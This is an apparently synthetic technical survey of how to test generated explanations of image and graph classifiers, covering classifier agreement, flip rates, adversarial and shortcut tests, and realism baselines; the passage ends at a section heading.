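# Checking generated explanations of a classifier against both the classifier and the data

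## Generated explanations and what they must satisfy

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a chest X-ray "enlarged heart" or "normal", or a molecule "mutagenic" or "not mutagenic". Most classifiers of images and molecules today are neural networks. They learn from labelled examples and store what they learn as numerical weights, which nobody can read as reasons. Explanation methods are meant to recover what the decisions depend on. Many mark up an existing input, for instance by colouring the pixels that most affect the output. Others produce a generated explanation, which is a new input (an image, graph, text or table row) offered as an account of what the classifier responds to. The model under study is called the explained classifier, and the model or search procedure that makes the new input is called the generator.

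*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to generate images as explanations. A heatmap over a photograph of a mole can highlight the lesion, but it cannot show which change of colour or texture would move the classifier from "benign" to "malignant". An archived photograph of a malignant lesion does not show this change either, because it comes from another patient and perhaps from another part of the body. A generated image can show the same mole on the same skin with only the relevant features altered.

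### Two kinds of generated explanation

A counterfactual is a changed version of a real input that the explained classifier assigns to a different class. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell set out the idea in 2017 with the example of a loan applicant whom a model rejected on an income of £30,000 but would have accepted on £45,000. For images, *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) took chest X-rays that a classifier rated healthy and generated versions that the classifier rated positive for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. If the heart is larger in the generated version and little else has changed, the classifier's output seems to depend on heart size.

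A class-level explanation is generated without a starting input and is meant to show which patterns the classifier associates with a whole class. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) explains a graph neural network that classifies compounds from MUTAG, a collection of chemical compounds labeled by their mutagenic effect on a bacterium. The network takes each compound as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. The method generates new graphs that the network places in a chosen class with high probability. Some are fragments, such as a nitrogen atom with two oxygens, and others are about the size of a whole molecule. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, prefer class-level explanations for auditing, because an auditor would need to examine a great many explanations of single inputs before concluding anything about the classifier as a whole. However, a class-level explanation has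 no original input to compare it with.

### The common objective

Most generators of either kind minimise some version of one sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(f(x'),\,y^{+}) \;+\; \lambda_r\,R(x') \;+\; \lambda_d\,d(x',\,x)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier being explained, $x'$ the generated explanation, $y^{+}$ the target class and $x$ the original input. The weights $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_d$ set how much the second and third terms count.

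The classification loss is small when $f$ assigns $x'$ to the target class. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that $f$ gives to $y^{+}$, which is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Minimizing the loss changes only the new input or the generator that produces it, while the classifier's weights stay fixed.

The realism term $R$ grows as $x'$ departs from real data. Real photographs lie near the data manifold, a small region of the space of all images, while almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static. Nobody has a formula for the manifold, so the term relies on a learned approximation. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, describe the usual ones. A variational autoencoder compresses inputs to a short code and rebuilds them, and the search then runs over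 codes instead of pixels. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real inputs from generated ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step, and gradients from the classifier guide the steps. Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion*, did not use a model of the data. One of their realism terms comes from a small network, trained alongside the classifier, that predicts the size of the classifier's error on an input.

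The distance term $d$, which applies only to counterfactuals, keeps $x'$ close enough to $x$ for the difference between them to be meaningful. In *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) removed this term from a diffusion-based generator that was adding eyeglasses to faces. The classifier's average confidence that glasses were present was still 99.3%, but the average distance from the original image rose from 0.6 to 4.7, and the pictures no longer resembled the original people.

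Not every method has all three terms. The 2017 formulation had no realism term, and the paper left images to later research. Thiagarajan and colleagues use all three, while Yue and colleagues need only the first two. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) writes the usual counterfactual search as a constrained problem: minimise the distance, subject to the decision flipping and to $x'$ lying on the data manifold. In a weighted sum, a very low classification loss can offset a poor realism score, or the reverse, so a finished optimisation guarantees neither a flipped decision nor a realistic output. A hard constraint prevents this only as far as the approximation of the manifold is accurate, so the output needs checking with either approach.

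### The two requirements

The check has two parts. A generated explanation $x'$ for target class $y^{+}$ should satisfy

$$f_{y^{+}}(x') \ge \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(x' \mid y^{+}) \ge \varepsilon .$$

The left-hand condition, classifier agreement, requires the explained classifier to give the target class a probability of at least a set threshold $\tau$. For a batch of counterfactuals, the corresponding measure is the flip rate, the share of attempts that change the classifier's decision. The right-hand condition, data realism, requires $x'$ to be a likely draw from $p(x \mid y^{+})$, the distribution of real inputs that truly belong to the target class. Because the first condition involves only the classifier and the second only the data, passing one is no evidence of passing the other.

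Published definitions differ enough that an explanation can pass one and fail another. For agreement, Vaeth and colleagues require only that the classifier give the target class a higher probability than any other class, which with ten classes can be little over 10%. Singla and colleagues required an output above 0.9 in their X-ray evaluation. For realism, Vaeth and colleagues put the threshold on the density of real data from all classes together. A neat handwritten nine that the classifier misread as a seven would pass that test as an explanation of "seven". It would fail the class-specific version in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023), which is written $x' \sim p(x \mid y^{+})$, meaning that $x'$ is drawn from the distribution of the target class. Strictly, that describes a way of producing inputs,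 so no single image can pass or fail it. A usable test needs a threshold on the density or on a statistic that stands in for it.

A generated explanation can easily agree with the classifier without being realistic. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from random pixels, mutated them, and kept whichever image scored highest for a class. Against a network trained on handwritten digits, images that look like television static reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. Against a network trained on 1.3 million photographs, the median was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, but static still reached 99% or more for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The same failure occurs in newer classifiers and with data other than images. For the non-mutagenic class of MUTAG, Yue and colleagues show one graph in which nearly every node connects to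 every other and one in which the nodes form a single chain. The explained classifier gives both a probability of nearly 100%, but a chemist can learn nothing from either. Wang and Shen attribute the failure to the search, because the score can peak far from any training data and maximising the score alone does nothing to avoid those peaks. A related failure occurs when the search starts from a real input and makes an adversarial change, which alters the output by exploiting a local irregularity of the classifier without changing the features that normally drive its decisions.

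In the same eyeglasses experiment, Vaeth and colleagues also produced the opposite case by removing only the classifier term from their generator. The faces stayed realistic, and by the paper's measure became slightly more so. Encoding them with the diffusion model took 0.5 fewer bits per dimension than encoding the originals, compared with 0.4 fewer for the full method. But the classifier's average confidence in "eyeglasses" fell from 99.5% to 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 49.1 points. With a spread that wide, individual images must have scored close to either 0 or 100%, so about half of them missed the class. Those images don't show what makes the classifier predict "eyeglasses", even if they look realistic.

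### An early generator trained for both

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (2019) was an early attempt to train one generator to meet both requirements. It uses a GAN, and the field has since moved to other generators, but each of its losses has a single, clear purpose.

The user supplies an image $x$ and a requested shift $\delta$ in the classifier's output $f(x)$, a probability between 0 and 1. An encoder $E$ compresses the image. The generator $G$ takes the compressed code and a condition $c$, which specifies which of several equal bins the classifier's output should fall into, and returns a new image $x_\delta$. Repeated shifts produce a series of images, such as a face growing steadily older as the classifier's output rises.

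The adversarial loss looks after realism. The discriminator $D$ scores an image together with its bin, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1-D(x,c))\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,1+D(x_\delta,c'))\big],$$

where $c$ is the real image's own bin and $c'$ the requested one. $D$ pays a penalty whenever a real image scores below 1 or a generated one above −1. The generator's loss is $-\mathbb{E}[D(x_\delta,c')]$, so it improves by making images that $D$ scores as real.

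A second loss compares the requested output with the achieved one. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two probability distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x)+\delta \,\|\, f(x_\delta)\big).$$

If the user requests 0.9, the loss is zero when the new image gets 0.9, about 0.23 when it gets 0.6, and about 1.76 when it gets 0.1. DISSECT (Ghandeharioun et al.), which builds on this method, uses the log loss instead, which differs from the divergence only by a term the generator cannot affect.

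Two further losses, used in place of the distance term, compare the generator's output with the original image $x$. The reconstruction loss, $\lVert x-G(E(x),c_f(x,0))\rVert_1$, sums the absolute pixel differences between $x$ and the generator's output for a shift of zero. The cycle loss, $\lVert x-G(E(x_\delta),c_f(x,0))\rVert_1$, makes the same comparison after the generator is given the altered image $x_\delta$ and the original classifier output as its target. Neither loss measures the difference between $x$ and $x_\delta$ directly, so in principle a large change adds nothing to either loss as long as the generator can undo it.

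Singla and colleagues retrained the model on a young/old face classifier, switching off a different loss each time. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of sets of real and generated images, and used a face-recognition network to check whether each generated image still showed the same person.

| Losses in use | FID (lower is better) | Same person |
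|---|---|---|
| All | 53.4 | 72.2% |
| No adversarial loss | 67.2 | 99.8% |
| No classifier loss | 44.9 | 99.4% |
| No reconstruction or cycle loss | 72.2 | 0.0% |

Dropping the classifier loss made the images more realistic, presumably because the generator could then return something close to the original. The two requirements therefore conflicted here, and choosing by FID alone would have favoured the version that explains least. Small differences in FID should be treated with caution, because raising the weight of the adversarial loss tenfold worsened the FID to 63.0, while raising it a hundredfold improved it to 44.3.

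The full method had mixed success on the X-rays. Measured with a separate network trained on other data to outline hearts, average heart size rose with the requested output, as expected for the disease. The generated images kept the shape and size of the lungs but lost finer anatomy such as the form of the collar bones. The heart-size result could also come from the discriminator, which learned from real X-rays sorted by the classifier's output. If large hearts are common among the high-scoring X-rays, the discriminator will favour them when a high output is requested, even if the classifier responds to something else that accompanies large hearts.

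Later methods kept the same requirements but changed how they generate explanations. DISSECT added a network that steers the generator towards several distinct ways of changing the same decision. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, describe GANs as often unstable to train and autoencoders as prone to producing blurry images, and treat diffusion models as the current standard.

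### Four properties and one overloaded word

The doubt about the enlarged hearts concerns faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier relies on. Agreement from the classifier is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Altmeyer and colleagues show this with a picture of a nine, which three methods turned into a "seven" for the same digit classifier. One result is almost indistinguishable from the original nine, another looks like an adversarial example, and the third, made with an autoencoder, looks much more like a seven. The classifier gives all three a very high probability of being a seven, so agreement cannot rank them. The third image's appearance does not establish its faithfulness either, since it may come from what the autoencoder learned about sevens. Altmeyer and colleagues therefore define faithfulness by the distribution that the classifier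 itself has learned, which may differ from the real one.

A realistic explanation is not necessarily faithful to the classifier either. Bender and colleagues distinguish explanation from image editing, which aims only for a polished picture. If a classifier relies on the background of its photographs, a crude counterfactual that reveals this is more useful than a polished one that hides it. Singla and colleagues tested for this kind of reliance by training a smile classifier on data in which every smiling face was male. When they asked for "not smiling", 35% of the generated faces also changed gender, compared with 8% for a classifier trained on balanced data. For "smiling", the figures were 12% and 7%, a much weaker sign of the same fault.

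Human plausibility is how convincing or sensible people find an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" in this sense and contrast it with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is wrong, its persuasiveness makes matters worse. They also claim that people's judgements cannot measure faithfulness at all, but this is disputed.

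Work on counterfactuals mostly uses "plausible" to mean realistic relative to the data. In *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), a counterfactual is plausible if its values are not outliers, and the measure is how accurately an autoencoder can rebuild it, without human judgment. Other authors equate this sense with plausibility to people. Oueslati and colleagues ask for changes that are plausible "from a human perspective", then interpret this technically as lying within the data manifold. *DocVCE* (2025) requires counterfactual document images to be close to the manifold on the grounds that this makes them realistic to people. That inference is unsafe because an X-ray with smudged collar bones may satisfy a lay reader but not a radiologist, even though its distance from the data is the same for both.

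"Fidelity" also has several meanings. Vaeth and colleagues use it for likelihood under the real data, Altmeyer and colleagues for a match with the classifier's predictions, and Bender and colleagues for a realistic change together with a strong response from the classifier. What a paper measures is therefore a better guide than the word it uses. An autoencoder's error or a distance to real samples measures fit to the data, a classifier's output measures agreement with that classifier, and only ratings by people measure human plausibility.

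## Checking the explained classifier's response

To check whether the explained classifier agrees with a generated explanation, a tester can give the classifier the finished explanation and compare its output with a target class and threshold chosen beforehand. The tester then counts every attempt, including failures, and reports the flip rate together with the probability of the target class. Skipping any of these steps can inflate the result. Even a correctly measured flip can come from a change that reveals little about how the classifier normally decides, so flips need further tests.

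### Measuring the flip rate

The check must query the explained classifier itself. Many generators search with a stand-in, a simpler or smoother model trained to imitate the classifier, and a stand-in can badly mispredict the classifier's response. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) explained a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats. They started with 6,144 directions in another network's internal representation and kept the few that a linear approximation of the classifier relied on. They then screened edits along each of those directions on the approximation. One direction, which an automatic tool had named "hertfordshire", flipped the approximation on 309 images, the second most of any direction screened. Only 4 of those flips were left after the team turned the edits into images, queried the real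 classifier and confirmed that the intended feature had moved, compared with 92 of 444 for a direction that adds or removes a water jet.

The search can use a stand-in for the classifier without harm if the final check uses the real one. The Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), which Bender and colleagues proposed in 2025, follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier but stops only when the original classifier's output crosses the threshold.

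The query should also use the image that people will see after all processing. *DocVCE* first generates a counterfactual of a scanned page, then restores patches of the original page, rejecting any restoration that changes the predicted class. With a ResNet classifier on the DocLayNet collection, this refinement therefore left the flip rate unchanged at 89.12%, but the mean target probability fell from 88.00% to 69.03%. According to the paper, every such drop is below its limit of 0.1, which is inconsistent with a mean drop of 19 points. The limit may apply to each restored patch rather than to the total.

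The result also depends on the target class and the threshold. *DocVCE* draws a target for each page at random from the five classes most similar to it (three on DocLayNet, which has only six). If the tester instead accepts whatever class the image ends up in, flips are easier to get and the tester fits the claim to the outcome. With only two classes, any flip reaches the target class, but the threshold still matters because an output of 0.51 counts as a flip and would fail a requirement of 0.9. The test should exclude inputs that the classifier already assigns to the target class. An overall rate can also hide target classes that the generator rarely reaches.

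Bender and colleagues define the flip rate's denominator as the number of inputs for which the generator attempted a counterfactual, so searches that crash or time out still count. If 20 of 100 searches time out and 60 of the other 80 succeed, the flip rate is 60%, not 75%. The flip rate also depends on the number of tries per input, because a generator that keeps the better of two tries will usually flip more inputs than one that gets a single try.

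### How the output moves

The flip rate records only where the classifier's output ended up. The counterfactual transition score, or COUT, also takes account of the route. The tester starts from the original image and copies in the changed pixels a few at a time, beginning with those that changed most. After each step $t$ the classifier gives a probability for the target class $y^{+}$ and for the original class $y$. The score is in essence the average difference between them:

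$$\mathrm{COUT}\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[f_{y^{+}}(x^{(t)})-f_{y}(x^{(t)})\Big].$$

It ranges from −1 to 1, and a high value means that the target class took the lead early and kept it.

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three diffusion-based generators on a classifier of smiling faces. DiME flipped the classifier's prediction for 90.0% of the faces and ACE for 77.5%, but DiME's COUT was −0.28 and ACE's was 0.24. CECAS, the paper's new method, reached 97.85% and 0.68. When the two class probabilities sum to one, a COUT of −0.28 corresponds to a target probability of 0.36, averaged over the steps from the original image to the edited one. Qiao and colleagues take the negative score as a sign that the classifier lacks confidence in DiME's flips. It could also mean that DiME's changes work only in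 combination, so the output changes little until most of them have been made. COUT cannot distinguish these cases, and the partly edited images it uses may be unlike anything in the training data.

Some generators, such as the progressive exaggeration method of Singla and colleagues, accept a requested probability, which the tester can then compare with the classifier's output. In *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024) requested 19 values per image, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They scored the results by correlation, accuracy (how often the output matched the request) and mean squared error.

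A high correlation can hide large errors in a generator's output. On handwritten zeros and ones, the method UDID had a correlation of 0.85 but an accuracy of 1.2% and a squared error of 0.088. A generator that returned 0 for every request below one half and 1 for every request above it would have a correlation of 0.87 and the same squared error. UDID therefore seems to have produced almost no intermediate outputs, although a correlation of 0.85 suggests that its outputs followed the requests fairly closely. The best method on those digits reached a correlation of 0.97, an accuracy of 54.2% and a squared error of 0.0055, which is a typical error of about 7 percentage points. Most of the generators in this comparison worked inside the representation of a classifier that Haselhoff and colleagues designed for the purpose, so other classifiers may be harder to steer.

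### Adversarial changes on the data manifold

A classifier can be irregular along the data manifold as well as away from it, so a generator that produces only realistic images can still make adversarial changes. Suppose that realistic faces vary along one scale, from a broad smile to a closed mouth, and that the classifier's score for "smiling" falls along this scale with small fluctuations. If the score dips below the threshold while the mouth is still clearly smiling, a search for the smallest realistic change that changes the classification will stop there. The resulting face is realistic and the classifier rates it "not smiling", but it gives no indication that the classifier responds mainly to the mouth.

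Bender and colleagues, citing a 2019 study by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, warn that such irregularities are common in image classifiers and that most diffusion-based generators have no mechanism for avoiding them. *DocVCE* reports adversarial results from preliminary experiments with a diffusion model. To address this, it compares the classifier's gradient with that of a second classifier implicit in the diffusion model, and discards the parts where the two differ by more than 45 degrees. However, the diffusion model learned the classes from the data, so the filter can also discard directions in which the explained classifier has learned something wrong, and an auditor would want to see those.

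Bender and colleagues test for adversarial changes after generation instead. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the explained classifier, a procedure called distillation, and start it from different random weights. They then give this copy every counterfactual that flipped the original. The non-adversarial rate is

$$\mathrm{NA}=\frac{N_{\text{flipped in both}}}{N_{\text{flipped}}}.$$

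The copy should reproduce the broad pattern of the classifier's responses but not the irregularities that depend on the classifier's particular weights, so a prediction flip that occurs in both models is less likely to be adversarial. The same test works for other types of input, including graphs.

The non-adversarial rate is calculated only over successful flips, so it should be reported with the flip rate. On one dataset, ACE had a non-adversarial rate of 100% but flipped only 3.4% of the inputs. The 2026 study by Bender and colleagues therefore adds a non-adversarial flip rate, the share of all inputs that flip in both models.

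### Tests with planted shortcuts

If a counterfactual also flips the prediction of a copy of the classifier, the flip is not peculiar to one set of weights, but the counterfactual still may not have changed the feature the classifier relies on. For most trained classifiers, nobody knows that feature in advance. Bender and colleagues avoided this problem by training classifiers on data with a planted shortcut, an irrelevant feature that predicts the label in the training set.

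They used three kinds of data. They made a version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, in which a mark resembling a copyright tag in the bottom right corner correlated with smiling. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer to classify these faces. The synthetic Square data show a small square on a plain background. The task is to judge the square's brightness, but the background's brightness correlates with it and the background fills far more pixels, so the classifier learns to use the background. In the tissue images of Camelyon17, all malignant samples came from one hospital and all benign ones from another. They also used two face tasks with no planted shortcut, classifying smiling and blond hair.

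All four generators in the comparison use diffusion models. DiME steers the denoising steps with the classifier's gradients, and FastDiME is a faster variant that limits the changes to parts of the image. ACE passes the gradients through the diffusion model to filter out noise, then restores pixels that did not need to change. SCE adds the smoothed copy of the classifier and prevents each new counterfactual from repeating the changes in earlier ones.

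Two further measures make use of the planted features. The dominant rate compares how often the counterfactuals change the stronger of two competing features with how often that feature prevails in the classifier's decisions:

$$\mathrm{DR}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}.$$

If the background decides 90% of cases where it conflicts with the square, but only 45% of the counterfactuals change the background, the dominant rate is 50%. The rate can exceed 100% when counterfactuals change the dominant feature too often.

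The other measure, the gain, asks whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. A simulated user who knows the correct answers picks out counterfactuals that flipped the decision without changing the relevant feature. These go back into the training set with their original labels, and the classifier trains on the enlarged set. The gain is the share of errors that this removes on test data without the shortcut:

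$$\mathrm{Gain}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{after}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{before}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{before}}}.$$

An improvement from 70% to 85% accuracy is a gain of 50%. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Data and classifier | Generator | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 |
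| | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 3.0 |
| | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 86.6 | 8.25 |
| | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Smile with tag, transformer | ACE | 59.0 | 54.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| | DiME | 90.0 | 15.6 | 87.5 | −0.4 |
| | FastDiME | 75.0 | 10.7 | 91.7 | 0.2 |
| | SCE | 66.5 | 63.9 | 100.0 | 30.9 |
| Square, ResNet-18 | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 0.0 |
| | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 | −3.3 |
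| | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 93.4 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 2.1 | −3.8 |
| | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 16.3 |
| | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 22.0 |

On the tagged faces with ResNet-18, DiME had a much higher flip rate than ACE, but only 12.4% of its flips transferred to the copy. That is 11% of DiME's attempts, compared with 19% of ACE's. The repair gains were 3.0% for DiME and 37.8% for ACE. DiME did much better on the same smiling task without the tag, where it flipped every face and 91.0% of the flips transferred. A generator's good results on one classifier are therefore weak evidence about its explanations of another.

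SCE had the highest gain in all four settings, but its lead in the non-adversarial rate should be discounted somewhat. Bender and colleagues rank it first on that rate for five of the six combinations of data and classifier, but their count leaves out ACE's perfect score, which was based on 3.4% of the Square images. SCE also has an advantage on this measure because it searches for changes that shift the output of one distilled copy, and the rate is then measured with another distilled copy. This is less of a concern for the gain, which is ultimately measured by accuracy on clean data. On the transformer, SCE's non-adversarial rate fell to 63.9% and its gain to 30.9%, a larger drop than the paper's phrase "fairly stable" suggests.

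The researchers then removed parts of SCE one at a time and repeated the Square test. Removing the smoothed copy cut the flip rate from 100% to 2%. Removing the diffusion model, which keeps the search near the data manifold, cut the non-adversarial rate from 96.1% to 41.4%, the flip rate from 100% to 48.5% and the gain from 93.4% to 32.8%. A realism constraint can therefore make an explanation more faithful, by keeping the search away from many irregularities it could otherwise exploit. Square is a favourable case, because its images vary in only four ways and a diffusion model can learn them almost completely.

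Another of these removals shows the limits of transfer. Without the component that confines changes to a few parts of the image, 93.6% of the flips still transferred to the second model, but the dominant rate dropped from 103.9% to 25.8%. Few of the counterfactuals displayed the background on which the classifier relied, and this failure was visible only because that shortcut had been planted.

A generator can also be designed to avoid shortcuts. CECAS, the method of Qiao and colleagues, penalises changes to features that correlate with the label without causing it. As they raised the penalty on the smiling task, the flip rate and COUT both fell steadily, and they conclude that many of the flips under weaker penalties had depended on shortcuts. If so, the classifier relies on those shortcuts, but anyone who sees only the counterfactuals made under a strong penalty cannot tell. Those counterfactuals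 may therefore explain this classifier poorly even if they illustrate well what a smile is.

### Flips that do not transfer

A serious objection to testing explanations on a second model is that the deployed classifier makes the decisions. If an odd texture flips its output, the classifier does respond to that texture. Discarding the flip because the second model behaves differently would make the classifier look more sensible than it is.

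In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) generated counterfactuals for neural networks trained on tables of data. They then trained 100 near-identical networks with different random seeds and another 100 with one training example left out. With one common search method on a dataset called Seizure, 94% of the retrained networks' verdicts on the counterfactuals differed from the original network's in both cases. Every one of those counterfactuals had changed the decision of the network it was made for. A loan applicant who plans to reapply after the bank updates its model has good reason to reject advice based on such counterfactuals. An auditor of the original model, however, has learned that its decisions near these inputs are fragile.

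Distillation answers part of the objection. Black and colleagues retrained their networks on the original labels, whereas a distilled copy learns from the classifier's own outputs. If the classifier consistently treats a corner tag as a sign of smiling, the copy can learn to do so too, but only from the images used in distillation. Suppose someone has tampered with the classifier so that a rare symbol always produces a certain class. If none of the distillation images contain the symbol, nothing trains the copy to respond to it, and the test would wrongly dismiss a counterfactual that reveals the tampering. The results should therefore list flips that fail to transfer under a separate heading, as evidence of fragility or of some unusual rule that needs investigation.

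The original classifier can provide some of the same evidence without a copy. Black and colleagues prove that when only a network's last layer changes, the local decision boundaries shift less where the output is confident and varies slowly. They built a search that moves a finished counterfactual to such a region. On the Seizure data, it cut mismatches from 94% to 4% for a missing training example and to 16% for a new seed. Distance from the original input was a poorer guide, explaining at most 17% of the variation in mismatches on any dataset. Searching an autoencoder's code space, which keeps counterfactuals closer to the data, also reduced mismatches in most cases (to 16% and 11% on Seizure), but the counterfactuals were about ten times as far from the original input.

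Transfer can also fail in the opposite direction. Bender and colleagues point out in the 2026 study that some adversarial patterns fool every classifier trained on the same data. Such a pattern passes the non-adversarial test without changing anything meaningful in the image. A planted shortcut is a stronger test here, because the tester knows which feature should change. But planting one requires training a new classifier, so the test validates the generator and not any single explanation of the deployed model. It also covers only the kinds of shortcut that someone thought to plant.

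### Three conditions for faithfulness

The 2026 study also states what these tests are meant to approximate. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the data manifold, $x$ the original image, $\tilde{x}$ the counterfactual, and $w$ the direction perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary near $x$. The counterfactual is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- **On the manifold:** $\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{M}$, so the image is realistic.
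- **Stable neighbourhood:** every realistic image within a small distance $\varrho$ of $\tilde{x}$ also receives the counterfactual class.
- **Aligned direction:** $|\cos(x-\tilde{x},\,w)|\approx 1$, so the change runs almost straight across the boundary.

The conditions need to be applied together. An ordinary adversarial attack follows the classifier's gradient, which is perpendicular to the boundary, so it can meet the alignment condition perfectly while violating the other two. Requiring realism as part of faithfulness is a choice, and it is debatable when the classifier has learned an unrealistic representation of a class.

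Nobody can check the conditions directly for photographs, because the manifold is unknown and has too many dimensions. Bender and colleagues use the non-adversarial rate as a proxy for stability and a revised dominant rate, called unbiasedness, for alignment. The unbiasedness score is $\exp(-|\ln r|)$, where $r$ is the ratio of actual to expected changes in the dominant feature. Changing the feature twice or half as often as expected scores 50%, whereas the older measure gave higher scores for changing it more often than expected.

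Their own generator, DiDAE, relies on a visual foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images. DiDAE expresses an image's internal representation as a combination of directions, ideally one per concept, such as hair colour. It moves the representation along one direction to the limit of the range found in real images, then uses a diffusion model to turn the result back into a picture. The search needs no gradients, so DiDAE made about 48 counterfactuals per second on the Square data, compared with 0.02 for SCE.

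For one test, the researchers trained a classifier to detect blond hair on faces in which sex predicted hair colour 98% of the time. DAE, an older method in the table, moves every image along the same direction for a given classifier. All figures are percentages.

| Generator | Non-adversarial flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Unbiasedness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 53.6 | 95.4 | 24.0 | 5.0 |
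| DiME | 19.5 | 19.9 | 48.6 | 16.0 |
| SCE | 96.5 | 96.5 | 77.9 | 23.4 |
| DiDAE | 58.9 | 82.7 | 72.3 | 35.5 |

DAE's flips transferred almost perfectly but hardly helped repair the classifier. Its single direction changes hair colour, sex and make-up together, so one cannot tell from the pictures which of these the classifier uses. SCE beat DiDAE on both transfer measures and on unbiasedness but had a smaller gain. Bender and colleagues found many faces with mask-like patches and odd textures in a random sample of SCE's outputs, and they suspect that these patterns fool both the classifier and its copy. The figures for DiME and SCE come from a single run each. On Camelyon17, DiDAE's gain of 35.0% exceeded SCE's 22.2% but varied by 10 points between runs. On Square, SCE's gain was larger, at 90.6% compared with 77.0% for DiDAE.

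The study treats the gain as the deciding measure, on the grounds that retraining on meaningless changes does not improve the classifier. But a high gain shows only that a generator produced some useful counterfactuals, not how many of the rest are misleading. DiME's gain on Square was 9.3% in the 2025 comparison and 69.1% in this one, even though only 8.0% of the images in this one yielded a flip that transferred. According to the paper, a few reasonable examples can be enough to repair a classifier on simple data.

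DiDAE can also rank the directions by how many confirmed flips each produces, and so can be used to look for shortcuts in a classifier that nobody has tampered with. The team tried this on the fireboat classifier, whose training photographs they had filtered so that fireboats had water jets and lifeboats did not. The water jet ranked first among 6,144 directions, and retraining raised accuracy on images without a jet from 93.4% to 98.1%. The test was somewhat easy because the team had used that same direction to filter the photographs, which guaranteed that the shortcut was among the candidates.

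A classifier of freight and passenger cars was trained on unfiltered photographs, with no planted shortcut. The ranking turned up graffiti, which earlier research had linked to freight cars, and railway tracks, a new finding with 40 confirmed flips. Retraining the classifier not to rely on tracks raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, but it had misclassified only 2 of the 45 test images with tracks, so the improvement is based on very few cases. The edited pictures also changed more than the tracks. Many replaced the whole scene with a view down the line, sometimes with no car in it, and the classifier labeled the empty track a freight car.

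## Checking resemblance to real data

An explanation that changes the classifier's prediction can still be unlike anything the classifier was built to handle. Testing for realism requires a reference set of real examples, a measure of distance from that set, and a threshold for that distance. Changing any of these can change whether an explanation counts as realistic.

### The reference and the baseline

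In an example from Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, a model values a house below £500,000, and adding bedrooms alone raises the valuation above that figure. The altered house is still fairly close to the data as a whole, because only one feature has changed. But it is unusual among houses valued above £500,000, the target class, because its floor area is still typical of a cheaper house. Comparing it with the target class would probably reveal this mismatch, which a comparison with all the data would probably miss.

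The target class is the better reference because $x'$ must be a likely draw from $p(x\mid y^{+})$. Its examples should be selected by their true labels. If the tester instead selects inputs that the classifier being explained assigns to the target class, the reference will include misclassified inputs, and an explanation that resembles them will pass.

A raw score means little without a baseline, which the tester can get by scoring held-out real examples of the target class in the same way. If a higher score $s$ means less realistic, the share of $n$ held-out examples that do no better than the explanation is

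$$q(x')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[s(x_i)\ge s(x')\big].$$

An explanation with $q=0.4$ is unremarkable, while one with $q=0.01$ scores worse than 99% of real examples. The baseline examples must also be absent from the scoring model's training data, because such models usually score their training data too favourably.

Some scores apply to one explanation at a time and others only to a whole set. A set can score well even if a few of its images are absurd, as long as most are good. Scoring each image separately doesn't detect a lack of variety, so a generator that returns the same perfect "seven" for every input would pass every time.

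### Scores for a single example

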